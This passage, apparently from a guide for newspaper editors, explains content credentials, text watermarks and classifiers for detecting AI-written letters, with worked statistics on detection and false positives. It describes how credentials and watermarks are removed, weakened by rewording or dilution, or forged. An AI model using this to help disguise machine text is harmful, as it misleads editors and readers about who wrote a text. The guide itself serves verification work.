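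The manifest can survive, as intended, if the sender pastes the whole answer into an email. It is lost if the sender leaves out the last line, retypes the text or sends a photograph of it. A very simple program can also delete the invisible characters, and Puccetti notes that this takes little expertise.

A small edit leaves the manifest in place, but the manifest no longer matches the text. This happens if someone corrects a comma, or if a word processor replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones, because the conversion to standard form treats them as different characters. If the editor pastes two signed letters into one document, Encypher's software finds more than one manifest and reports an error.

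Unicode specialists have also objected to the scheme. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) point out that the characters are valid but that C2PA uses them in a way the standard forbids. Unicode has already deprecated or abandoned several attempts to carry extra information in invisible characters, including a set of language tags. Constable and Hadley accept that a block at the end of a text is unlikely to interfere with searching or display, the usual complaint about such characters. But the scheme may depend on text-cleaning software preserving a sequence that the standard doesn't recognise, and developers have little reason to make it do so.

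According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the C2PA specification reserves the method for cases where no other embedding is feasible. Source code and similar files can carry the credential in a visible block inside a comment, and a web page can hold a manifest, or a link to one, in the part of its code that browsers don't display. A newspaper could sign its online articles that way, but a paragraph copied from an article would not include the credential.

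### Looking up a lost credential

If a credential is no longer attached to a file, the editor may be able to find a copy of the credential. The signer must have stored the manifest in a searchable collection, which C2PA calls a manifest repository, and recorded a "soft binding", a way to recognise the content after its bytes have changed. A soft binding can be an invisible watermark that contains an identifier, or a fingerprint, a short digest that is the same or nearly the same for close copies.

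C2PA gives the example of a photojournalist who adds a watermark to a picture because some platforms strip metadata. A reader later finds the picture on social media without its manifest. His browser reads the watermark, sends the identifier to a repository and gets the manifest back. If the platform has also compressed the picture, the hash in the manifest won't match, so the reader relies on the watermark to connect the two. To guard against someone copying the watermark onto a different picture, the signer can store a fingerprint of the original in the manifest, and the browser can compare it with the picture on the screen.

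C2PA's lookup interface accepts text files as well as images, sound and video, so the standard allows the same process for a letter. A fingerprint search of a repository containing a billion short texts would produce false matches, just as a search of a provider's log does. Looking up an exact hash would avoid false matches, but it would find the letter only if nobody had changed a character.

A watermark would need to hold an identifier of about 30 bits to identify one manifest among a billion, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. The software would have to recover all of those bits from 200 tokens. Claude's watermark holds no information about the chat, so it can't identify a manifest. At most it could lead to a general statement that Claude processed the text, which the editor would already know from detecting the watermark.

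A letter pasted from one of these chatbots probably never had a manifest to recover. Anthropic puts watermarks in text and credentials on files, and Mistral also adds its metadata to files. Neither company mentions a repository of manifests when describing how it marks text. The standard allows recovery, but the editor cannot count on it for her letter in late 2026.

### What the providers sign in late 2026

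The three providers differ in what they sign, and each has a public page for checking files.

| Provider | Where it attaches credentials | Public checker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported file types that Claude creates, with PNG, JPEG and SVG as named examples | A page that reads Claude's credentials and doesn't check text |
| OpenAI | Images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API | A page for supported images |
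| Mistral | File types that can hold the metadata, always in its Vibe assistant and on request through its API and Studio | A verification page, as well as an API for other software |

OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to images since 2024 and now also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark that can survive when the metadata doesn't. It describes no credentials for documents or text in its June 2026 statement on marking. Anthropic supports credentials for every model on its current list, but only where Claude itself creates the file. This includes files created in Anthropic's own apps, on its developer platform, and by the versions of Claude on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds that can generate files. If a company uses its own software to build a PDF from Claude's text, the file won't have a credential from Anthropic.

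Mistral announced its system on 2 December 2026. Its signatures include a timestamp. Marking is always on for people who use Vibe, except with models that transcribe speech or read scanned text, and it is off for developers unless they ask for it. If the sender used a letter-writing app built on Mistral's API, the app's developer decided whether the file would carry a mark.

Many people use AI models through document software, so the companies that make that software matter too. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes C2PA metadata that the company scheduled for August 2026 across its creative and document products, including for text and some models from other companies. A PDF could then have a credential from Adobe even though another company's model wrote the text, so an editor needs to check both the signer's name and the software listed in the manifest.

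She doesn't have to try every provider's page. C2PA is an open standard, so a general C2PA reader can open any of these credentials and show who signed the file. The providers' pages are useful for confirming a result, and Anthropic's checker runs in her browser, so the letter never leaves her computer. That checker won't work if the letter is in the body of an email. Anthropic checks text with a separate watermark detector, which news organisations can request access to.

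## Testing for a watermark with the provider's key

A watermark consists of word choices, so it can reach the editor even if the sender pastes the letter into an email. A watermark test works from the wording alone, as a text classifier does, but it resembles a log search in two ways. The provider must have added the watermark while its model was writing the letter, and the editor usually needs the provider to do the checking, because the pattern is invisible without the provider's secret key. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot run the test because the companies tightly control their detectors and keys.

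The provider compares a questioned text with a short key, so it doesn't have to store the letter or the billions of other texts its models have written. Generating more text therefore doesn't raise the false positive rate, whereas it would in a log search with a fixed threshold.

### How SynthID-Text marks a text

Google's and Anthropic's watermarks both use SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Nature, 2024). Before the model picks each token, the software combines the secret key with the last few tokens (four, in Google DeepMind's standard version) to produce a seed. The seed looks random, but the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same seed.

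The software uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if it had tossed a coin for each. I will call a token with a score of 1 "favoured". After "The weather today was cold and", the favoured tokens might include "grey" and "sugary" but not "overcast". After different words, a different half of the vocabulary is favoured.

The scores then influence which token the model writes, through what the paper calls a tournament. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates at random using the model's probabilities. If the key favours only one of them, that one wins. Otherwise the software picks either at random. "Sugary" will hardly ever win, even when the key favours it, because it will hardly ever be drawn.

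Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 62% and "grey" 38%, leaving out "sugary" for simplicity. If the key favours only "overcast", then "grey" is chosen only when both candidates are "grey". That happens 0.38 × 0.38 = 14.4% of the time, so the probability of "overcast" rises to 85.6%. If the key favours only "grey", the probability of "overcast" falls to 0.62 × 0.62 = 38.4%. These two probabilities average to 62%, the original probability. A key that favours both words, or neither, leaves the 62% unchanged. Averaged over all possible keys, the model writes "overcast" exactly as often as it would without a watermark.

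In general, if token i has the probability p(i) and the score g(i), and G is the total probability of all the favoured tokens, one round of the tournament changes the probability to

p′(i) = p(i) · (1 + g(i) − G).

The standard version of SynthID-Text has 30 rounds, each with its own set of scores. A real tournament of that size would need 2^30 (about a billion) candidates for every token, so the software applies the formula 30 times instead.

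To test a letter, the detector needs the key and the text but neither the prompt nor the model. It splits the letter into tokens, works out the seed at each position from the tokens just before it, and recovers the scores that the letter's actual tokens had. If g(t, r) is the score of token t in round r, and there are T tokens and m rounds, the simplest test statistic is the average

score = Σ g(t, r) / (m · T).

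Text from a person, or from a model that doesn't use the key, should average about 0.5, because the key had no influence on the choice of tokens. Watermarked text should average higher. The detector can work on an excerpt, since each seed depends only on nearby words.

### Counting the favoured tokens

With a single round, averaging the scores is the same as counting favoured tokens. In a letter of n tokens that someone wrote without the key, about n/2 will be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of √n/2. If the detector counts k favoured tokens, the distance from chance in standard deviations is

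z = (k − n/2) / (√n/2).

For the editor's 200-token letter, chance gives about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A count of 125 is 3.5 standard deviations above chance, which luck alone would produce in roughly one letter in 4,000. A 400-token letter with the same proportion has 250 favoured tokens, which is 5 standard deviations above chance and would happen by luck in about one letter in 3 million. Doubling the length doubles the surplus of favoured tokens, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of 1.4.

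A share of 62.5% is about what this one-round scheme produces when the model has a real choice of words. The expected share of favoured tokens is

1/2 + (1 − Σ p(i)²) / 4,

where the sum runs over all the tokens the model could choose. For the choice between "overcast" and "grey" it comes to 61.8%. If all 200 choices were as open as that one, the letter would contain about 124 favoured tokens on average, and some letters would have more or fewer by luck. A false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 117, which about 85% of such letters would reach. At 400 tokens, over 99% would.

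Detection is much less reliable on very short texts. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind has said its method can work on as few as three sentences. If those sentences had 60 tokens and equally open choices, the one-round test would catch only about a quarter of them at the same false positive rate. SynthID-Text gets more evidence from its 30 rounds, but length still matters for the same reason.

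The calculation assumes that each token's score is independent, and repetition can break that assumption. If a resident writes "the bus lanes on Harcourt Street" five times, the same tokens follow the same context each time and get the same scores. If the phrase happens to score high, that chance result counts five times, which makes a false positive more likely. A detector can avoid this by counting each repeated sequence only once.

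A person whose prose happens to sound like a chatbot's is no more likely to match the key than anyone else.

### How textGrain and Mistral's scheme differ

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026) describes early watermarks as raising the scores of favoured tokens before the model chooses. This makes the model use those tokens more often than it otherwise would. Later schemes, including SynthID-Text, leave the average probabilities alone and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are still unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows pi can later recognise the sequence.

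One such method is based on a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate token a number u between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 62% and gets u = 0.3, while "grey" has 37.6% and gets u = 0.7. Their values are 0.14 and 0.39, so the software writes "grey". Averaged over all keys, each token is still chosen with its original probability. The detector checks whether the tokens' u values are close to 1 more often than chance would explain. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes an open-source version for vLLM, a program for running language models, which lets a company that hosts an open-weight model add a watermark with its own key.

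The drawback is that the key and the context completely determine the choice, so two people who give the model the same request could get the same letter word for word, which would almost certainly not happen without a watermark.

Mistral deals with this by keeping several sets of keys, which it calls keyrings, and choosing one at random for each request. This restores some variety, but the detector then has to try every set. If it tried 16 sets and allowed each a false positive rate of 0.1%, the total could reach 1.6%, so each set needs a stricter threshold. A log search has the same problem on a far larger scale, because every stored text is another chance of a false match.

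OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, limits how much influence the key has. Li Xiang, the first author of the technical paper, explained the idea to the Chinese journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, using another sentence about the weather. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average is still 50%. With any one key, though, the choice is less random. Entropy, the usual measure of randomness, is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.88 bits for a 70/30 choice, so this key uses up 0.12 bits. A key that fully determined the word would use up the whole bit. textGrain works within an entropy budget, which a provider can raise for a stronger signal or lower for more varied answers.

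To test whether watermarking makes writing worse, Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's answers and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for answers with and without the watermark. According to Anthropic, it found no statistically significant difference.

### Where the watermarks are switched on

Google was the first of these companies to watermark text in a product, adding SynthID-Text to the Gemini app and website. The others followed in the second half of 2026, after the European Union's AI Act began to require providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way.

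| Provider | Scheme | Marked by default | Not marked by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Text from supported Claude models in all its products and on partners' clouds, worldwide | Text from models without watermark support |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU | ChatGPT and Codex text elsewhere; text from the API |
| Mistral | Keyrings | Text from its Vibe assistant | Text from the API and Studio |

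The three companies made quite different choices. Anthropic marks everything, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn the watermark off. Anthropic's list of supported models now includes many released before the legal deadline. For six of the older ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

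OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026 and said it would reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that API customers anywhere can turn it on for certain models, but that OpenAI decided against making it a global default at launch. So a letter written with ChatGPT in Dublin may have a watermark, while one written in Boston normally would not. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

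Mistral applies its watermark on the same terms as its file credentials, so Vibe users cannot avoid it and developers have to ask for it. According to *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mistral never marks source code and cites European Commission guidelines that exempt it.

### What length and subject matter do to the signal

Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own tests, its detector caught roughly 80% of unedited psychology passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, with the false positive rate set to a target of 1%. A ChatGPT letter as long as the editor's would therefore have about a one-in-five chance of getting past the test, even if the sender hadn't edited it.

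The one-round example gave similar figures, 85% and over 99%, but it treated every word choice as equally open. Real passages vary in how many open choices they have, and a longer one with few may still have too weak a signal to detect. That could be why OpenAI's detector missed one passage in twenty at 400 tokens.

Mistral reports detection rates of 91–95% for 256-token outputs from one of the models it tested, at a stricter target of 0.1%, and ranks its method above both SynthID-Text and textGrain for a similar loss of variety. OpenAI said that textGrain matched or beat the other approaches it tried, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for the comparison. Each company ran its own tests and reported good results for its own method, so the rankings deserve some caution. The two sets of detection rates also come from different models and texts, so the editor can't tell from them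 which watermark she is more likely to detect.

Subject matter can affect detection as much as length does. OpenAI found that detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less freedom in its wording. If the model is 99% sure of each next token, the formula for favoured tokens gives an expected share of only 50.5%, or about 101 favoured tokens in a 200-token passage instead of the 100 expected without a watermark. The passage would have to be around 55,000 tokens long for the average count to reach the 1% threshold.

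For the same reason, names, dates, quotations and most computer code hold little or none of the watermark, although Anthropic says that code comments, which are in ordinary language, can hold some. The watermark would therefore be harder to detect in a letter that consists mainly of figures from the council's traffic survey than in one that argues about the bus lanes.

Proofreading leaves little signal for a related reason. When a resident asks a model to correct her grammar, it copies most of her words, and each copied word is close to certain. If the model chooses eight words of its own in a 200-token letter, they add about one favoured token to the 100 expected by chance, too few to detect. If it rewrites half of the letter with choices as open as "overcast" and "grey", the expected total is 112, still below the threshold of 117, and only about a quarter of such letters would test positive.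 Rewording by the sender similarly weakens the signal by replacing the model's choices.

A test can also miss marked text in a longer document. If 200 tokens from a model sit inside a 1,000-token article that a person wrote, the expected total is about 524 favoured tokens, only 1.5 standard deviations above chance. The editor could ask for a test of each paragraph, but ten tests at a 1% false positive rate give an entirely human article almost a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. Mistral warns that its detector may also make the opposite error and flag a whole document when a model wrote only part of it.

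### What a detected watermark proves

If Anthropic's detector finds its watermark in the letter, the editor can conclude that Claude probably processed the text and chose many of its words. This supports both the AI claim and the provider claim. The evidence is stronger the further the result lies above chance, so she should ask for the score, or the probability of getting such a result by luck, as well as a yes or no. A result exactly at the 1% threshold is much weaker evidence than one five standard deviations above chance.

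She can't tell from the result whether Claude composed the letter or only translated or heavily edited it. The sender may never have used Claude. If the letter quotes three paragraphs of a campaign leaflet that Claude wrote, the detector may find the leaflet's watermark. Someone could also forge a watermark to make a text look like Claude's.

These tests can't show which account generated a text. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds the company's watermark and doesn't identify the user or reveal prompts. Anthropic says its watermark has no bearing on who owns a text or is legally responsible for it.

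A watermark identifies the key, which may belong to a service rather than to the company that trained the model. Vibe also offers other companies' models, and Mistral watermarks their output too, so a positive test for Mistral's watermark could mean that a different company's model wrote the letter inside Vibe. Organisations that run Mistral's software on their own computers set their own secret keys, and Mistral's detector would need those keys to recognise their text. Anthropic, by contrast, applies Claude's watermark to the model wherever customers use it, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

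Anthropic's detector can't show the editor whether the sender used ChatGPT or Gemini, because they use different keys. Even a positive result doesn't rule them out, since the sender may have drafted the letter with one model and revised it with another. If she asks three companies to test a letter that a resident wrote without AI, and each test has a 1% false positive rate, there is about a 3% chance that at least one company will wrongly find its watermark.

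## Classifying a text by its wording

A text classifier needs neither a record nor a key, so the editor can try one as soon as the letter arrives. She pastes in the 150 words and gets back a label or a percentage. The classifier is either a likelihood test, which measures how predictable the letter is to a language model, or a trained classifier, a neural network that has learned to tell human from AI writing using large collections of both.

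### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model can score a text as well as write one, because it can calculate the probability it would have given to each token in the letter. The simplest likelihood test averages the logarithms of those probabilities over the letter's n tokens:

S = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens).

A low S means the model would often have generated the same words. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, calculated S for Czech texts with a small Llama model. Texts written by GPT-4o averaged 2.14, and published human prose, mostly from newspapers and magazines, averaged 3.30. The Llama model therefore gave a typical token a probability of about 12% in the AI texts and 4% in the human ones.

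That gap depends on the genre. Thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34, nearly as predictable as GPT-4o's prose. A threshold that suits newspaper articles would flag a great many of them. Memorised passages, which also produce false matches in a log search, cause a worse error. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, cite the Declaration of Independence as a human text that such tests get wrong.

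Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, got round part of this problem by comparing each text with slightly altered copies of itself. If x is the letter, x̃ is an altered copy and p is the probability that the suspected model gives to a whole text, then

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃).

The score d measures how much less probable the letter becomes under the model when a few of its words change. A model mostly picks words with high probability, so a change usually swaps a likely word for a less likely one, and d is large. A person chooses words without regard to the model's probabilities, so changing them raises the letter's probability about as often as it lowers it, and d stays near zero. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as curvature, where an AI text is near a local peak in the model's probabilities and a human text could be anywhere on the slope.

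To calculate d, they made 100 altered copies of the text, each time blanking out two-word stretches until 15% of the words were gone and having another model (T5) fill the gaps. They then divided d by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. If the editor's letter has a log probability of −420 and its copies average −436 with a standard deviation of 8, the letter is two standard deviations above its copies, which suggests the model wrote it. A letter that a resident wrote might score −520, about the same as its copies' average of −519.

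DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles by GPT-NeoX, an open model, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier test of this kind. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It summarises performance across all thresholds, so a high value doesn't guarantee a good detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

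The method needs the suspected model's own probabilities, which were not available for ChatGPT, so testers usually substitute an open model. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) reduced the computation by examining the probability of each token in its context instead of rescoring a hundred copies, but it also needs a substitute when the real model is closed. Substitutes also go out of date. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested four free detectors, two of them likelihood tests, on abstracts from the journal PNAS that had been rewritten by 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models. At a 1% false positive rate, each detector missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every version.

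### How Pangram and GPTZero learn the difference

Engineers train a classifier by showing a neural network texts labelled human or AI and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. What it learns depends on the examples. If all the human texts were newspaper articles and all the AI texts were product descriptions, the network might learn to recognise product descriptions rather than AI writing.

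Pangram pairs human texts with AI texts that closely match their content, so that the two differ mainly in who chose the words. Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common, and had models write "synthetic mirrors" of human documents. For the texts in their benchmark, one method was to ask a model to title an essay and then to write an essay with that title.

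Mirroring all 28 million human documents would have cost too much, and most pairs would not have improved the network because it already classified them easily. So the engineers trained a first version on a smaller set and ran it over the remaining human documents. They had models write mirrors of the ones it wrongly flagged as AI, added both texts in each pair to the training set, and trained again. This method, called hard negative mining, concentrates training on the human texts that look like AI writing, which cause false positives.

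GPTZero, Pangram's main competitor, was also trained on human and AI texts, according to *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The company collects public datasets and generates its own AI texts with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. It removes accidental clues such as formatting before training. Users can dispute a result, and engineers group the disputed documents to find genres that need more examples.

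GPTZero sorts documents into three classes: human, AI and mixed. Adam and colleagues point out that a score of 50% from a two-class tool is ambiguous, because it could mean that half the document is AI-written or that the tool cannot classify any of it with confidence. The AI class has finer labels, including "polished" for text that a person wrote and a model improved. To make training examples for that label, engineers have a model edit human documents and measure how much the wording changed. They discard the most lightly edited documents, which would teach the network to flag human writing, and the most heavily edited, which a model could have written without seeing the original.

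GPTZero is a network trained on labelled examples, according to the company's own paper. The company says it chose this approach because it outperformed likelihood tests, which measure how surprising a text's words are, on familiar kinds of text. GPTZero still has a reputation as a likelihood test, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested it in 2026, describes it as one.

### The failures of 2023

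OpenAI released a trained classifier early in 2023. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a GPT model trained further on human writing and on the output of 34 language models. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, and many people concluded that nobody could recognise AI text if the maker of ChatGPT couldn't.

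In an equally damaging study from that year, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. According to Al Ali and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of the American students' essays. About a fifth of the Chinese students' essays were flagged by all seven detectors. Liang and colleagues attributed the errors to predictable wording. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of more common words, and a likelihood test treats common words as a sign of AI.

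Al Ali and colleagues found the opposite in Czech. Essays by learners averaged 3.48 on the predictability measure and essays by native schoolchildren 3.19, so the learners' writing was less predictable and looked less like a model's. The researchers traced this to grammar mistakes. A misspelt word is improbable and raises the score, while a small vocabulary lowers it. Mistakes had the larger effect in Czech, which has many word endings. They also tested three types of detector, one of them commercial, on both groups and found no systematic bias against the learners.

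For English, Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram flagged none of the 91 essays from Liang's study, which they had kept out of its training data. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by secondary school pupils learning English and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. These are the vendor's own results, but a fall from 61% to zero on the same essays is too large to attribute to a favourable choice of test. The change of method explains it, because a classifier trained on plenty of learners' prose labelled "human" should not learn to treat simple words as a sign of AI.

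Classifiers can put people writing in a second language at a disadvantage. These writers have more reason than others to have a model translate their drafts, and a classifier will probably label a translated letter as AI-generated.

### Accuracy on plain AI text

Vendors' benchmarks tend to favour the vendor. In Pangram's test, by Emi and Spero, Pangram was 99% accurate and GPTZero missed 10% of AI texts. In GPTZero's test, by Adam and colleagues, GPTZero caught more than 97% in every genre, while Pangram's detection rate fell below 90%. Independent tests are more useful. One, in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), ranked seven detectors by a combined accuracy score, with Pangram first at 0.982 and GPTZero second at 0.909. Originality.ai, a third commercial tool, caught a lot of AI text but also wrongly flagged more human text.

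The largest differences between evaluations come from the texts they use. Epoch AI collected 495 human-written passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022, from blogs, fiction and scientific papers. It had three leading models write 297 passages from simple prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts averaging about 180 words and had Gemini 3 Flash write new ones from the full articles. Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram 5,000 human-written abstracts and 400 rewrites from each of 23 model versions.

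| Evaluation | AI texts from | Classifier | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| | | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| | | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| Karr and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Pangram | 0 of 306 | 2.6% |
| | | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 15.7% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 23 OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba versions | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the version |

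The figures for Karr and colleagues are for abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, when their authors could not have used a chatbot.

Pangram's false positive rate on old human text is very low. A result of 0 in 495 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, but 1 in 5,000 lowers that limit to about 0.1%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller check in which Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from a standard benchmark and caught every text from three recent models. If either tool labels the editor's letter as AI, a false alarm on unaided human writing is possible but unlikely. A "human" label is less reliable, because the share of AI texts that the tools miss ranges from almost none to four in five.

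The length of the editor's letter is another reason for caution. At 150 words, it is much closer in length to the abstracts than to Epoch AI's 500-word passages. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, covers 1,992 passages in six genres, from news to résumés, with AI versions by four models. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes its finding that Pangram makes almost no errors of either kind, but that finding applies only to passages of medium length or longer.

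Detection also depends on the prompt. When Epoch AI showed each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the AI passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote. A sender might ask for such an imitation without meaning to deceive anyone, for example because they have written to the newspaper for years and want the new letter to sound like their others.

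Two good classifiers can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of the human ones but only 392 of the AI ones. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so the comparison can't show which tool was right about the other 108 AI-labelled articles. But GPTZero misses more AI text than Pangram in most outside tests, so a "human" verdict from GPTZero would often not have overturned an "AI" verdict from Pangram.

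### Edited text and unfamiliar genres

Karr and colleagues also had Gemini improve the prose of existing abstracts, using a prompt that asked it to make the writing sound more human and required at least some changes. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 48% of the same two groups. The editing went beyond correcting commas, but the ideas and most of the content were still the authors' own. Whether these flags count as false positives therefore depends on the newspaper's rule about polishing.

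Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of edited abstracts it flagged fell only from 85% to 80%. GPTZero's "mixed" label doesn't solve it either. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave an "AI" label to university application essays from before ChatGPT, but that counting "mixed" results as AI use made false positives much more common. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident verdicts. A "mixed" label on the editor's letter is therefore much weaker evidence than an "AI" label.

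Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unedited abstracts from 2023–25, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The rates varied widely by subject, with Pangram flagging 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues connect high scores with long and academic words, which are common in the humanities. But neither tool flagged any abstracts from 2013–15, including those in theology, so the subject's vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Some of the recent authors had probably used AI, but no record exists of which ones did, so the editor can't use these figures to determine how often the tools are wrong about current writing.

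Older or simpler classifiers can fail badly on a genre they haven't seen. Al Ali and colleagues trained one on word frequencies in published Czech prose. It was 99% accurate on similar prose but flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT as AI-written. Networks that learn from millions of varied documents do better. Emi and Spero removed every email from Pangram's training data and tested it on the Enron archive, a collection of company emails made public after Enron's collapse. It flagged 0.8% of the real emails and missed about 2% of AI imitations. After they added emails to the training data, it made no errors on a further 1,000. These evaluations don't list letters to the editor among their genres. The closest are opinion articles, reviews and emails. A newspaper could check the tool by running a few hundred letters from its 2019 archive through it and counting the flags.

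### What happens when a new model comes out

Pangram missed 79.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. The version of Pangram tested dated from May, so it had presumably not been trained on that model's text. Nakajima and Mizuno studied this problem by training their own classifiers, each on about 3,200 human abstracts and the same number of AI rewrites. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

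A classifier trained on the same model version it was checking caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. Detection is usually harder, because editors see a new model's text before engineers can add it to the classifier's training data. The researchers simulated this by training only on earlier versions from the same company. Detection stayed above 85% for 18 of 20 new versions, but fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

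Those two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. Nakajima and Mizuno compared word frequencies for every pair of versions and found that the more two vocabularies differed, the less well a classifier trained on one version worked on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). Accuracy therefore depends more on whether a company has changed how its models write than on how many months have passed. A classifier trained only on GPT-4 detected at most 0.6% of rewrites from GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions, but one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still detected 86% from Qwen3.8.

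Training a classifier only on the newest models doesn't work either. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, and the editor may still receive letters from people using old software. The researchers tried two ways of covering all the versions. Running all 23 classifiers side by side caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it flagged 11.9% of human abstracts because each classifier added some false positives. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions kept false positives to 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included that model.

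Commercial developers handle this with frequent updates. Pangram reported that after GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, its engineers generated new training texts the next day, trained on the 15th and 16th, and released the update on the 17th. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that it had been labelling text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human for some weeks, and issued version 3.3 to correct the problem. According to the Pangram (2026) model card, a bug fix on 18 May then changed under 3% of verdicts. The company retired that version at the end of September.

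A classifier's verdict on a text can change when the tool is updated, so an AI text that passed in September might be flagged in December. If the editor wants to rely on a verdict later, she should record the tool, its version and the date, and keep the letter so that she can run it again. Published accuracy figures apply only to the models tested, so she should give a "human" label less weight in the weeks after a major model release.

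### Recognising which model wrote a text

Classifying a text as AI-generated does not establish which provider's model wrote it. Models differ in style, as the vocabulary comparison shows, so a program might in principle recognise ChatGPT's prose or Claude's. But Puccetti notes that the methods scholars use to attribute texts to human authors have consistently fallen short on AI text.

Models from about the same time resemble each other, which makes it difficult to attribute a text by its wording. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, a classifier trained only on OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time, but one trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of rewrites by OpenAI's later GPT-5.4. So if the GPT-4o classifier flagged the letter, the editor could not conclude that OpenAI's model wrote it. These classifiers were trained only to separate AI from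 human text, and one trained to separate companies might find differences that they missed. But the results suggest that wording reveals a model's generation more readily than its maker. The study didn't include Anthropic's or Google's models.

DetectGPT seems better suited to the task, because it measures a text against one particular model. The editor could in theory calculate d under every candidate model and see which gives the highest value, but she would need each model's probabilities, which companies rarely publish in full. A high value also wouldn't single out one model, since Mitchell and colleagues note that other models, often smaller ones, work well as substitutes for the true source. When Al Ali and colleagues scored texts with a Llama model, those by a larger Llama averaged 1.97 and those by GPT-4o about 2.13. They suggest the two Llamas' shared ancestry as the likely reason.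 Individual texts varied by about 0.3 either way, so the difference is too small to identify the source of a single letter.

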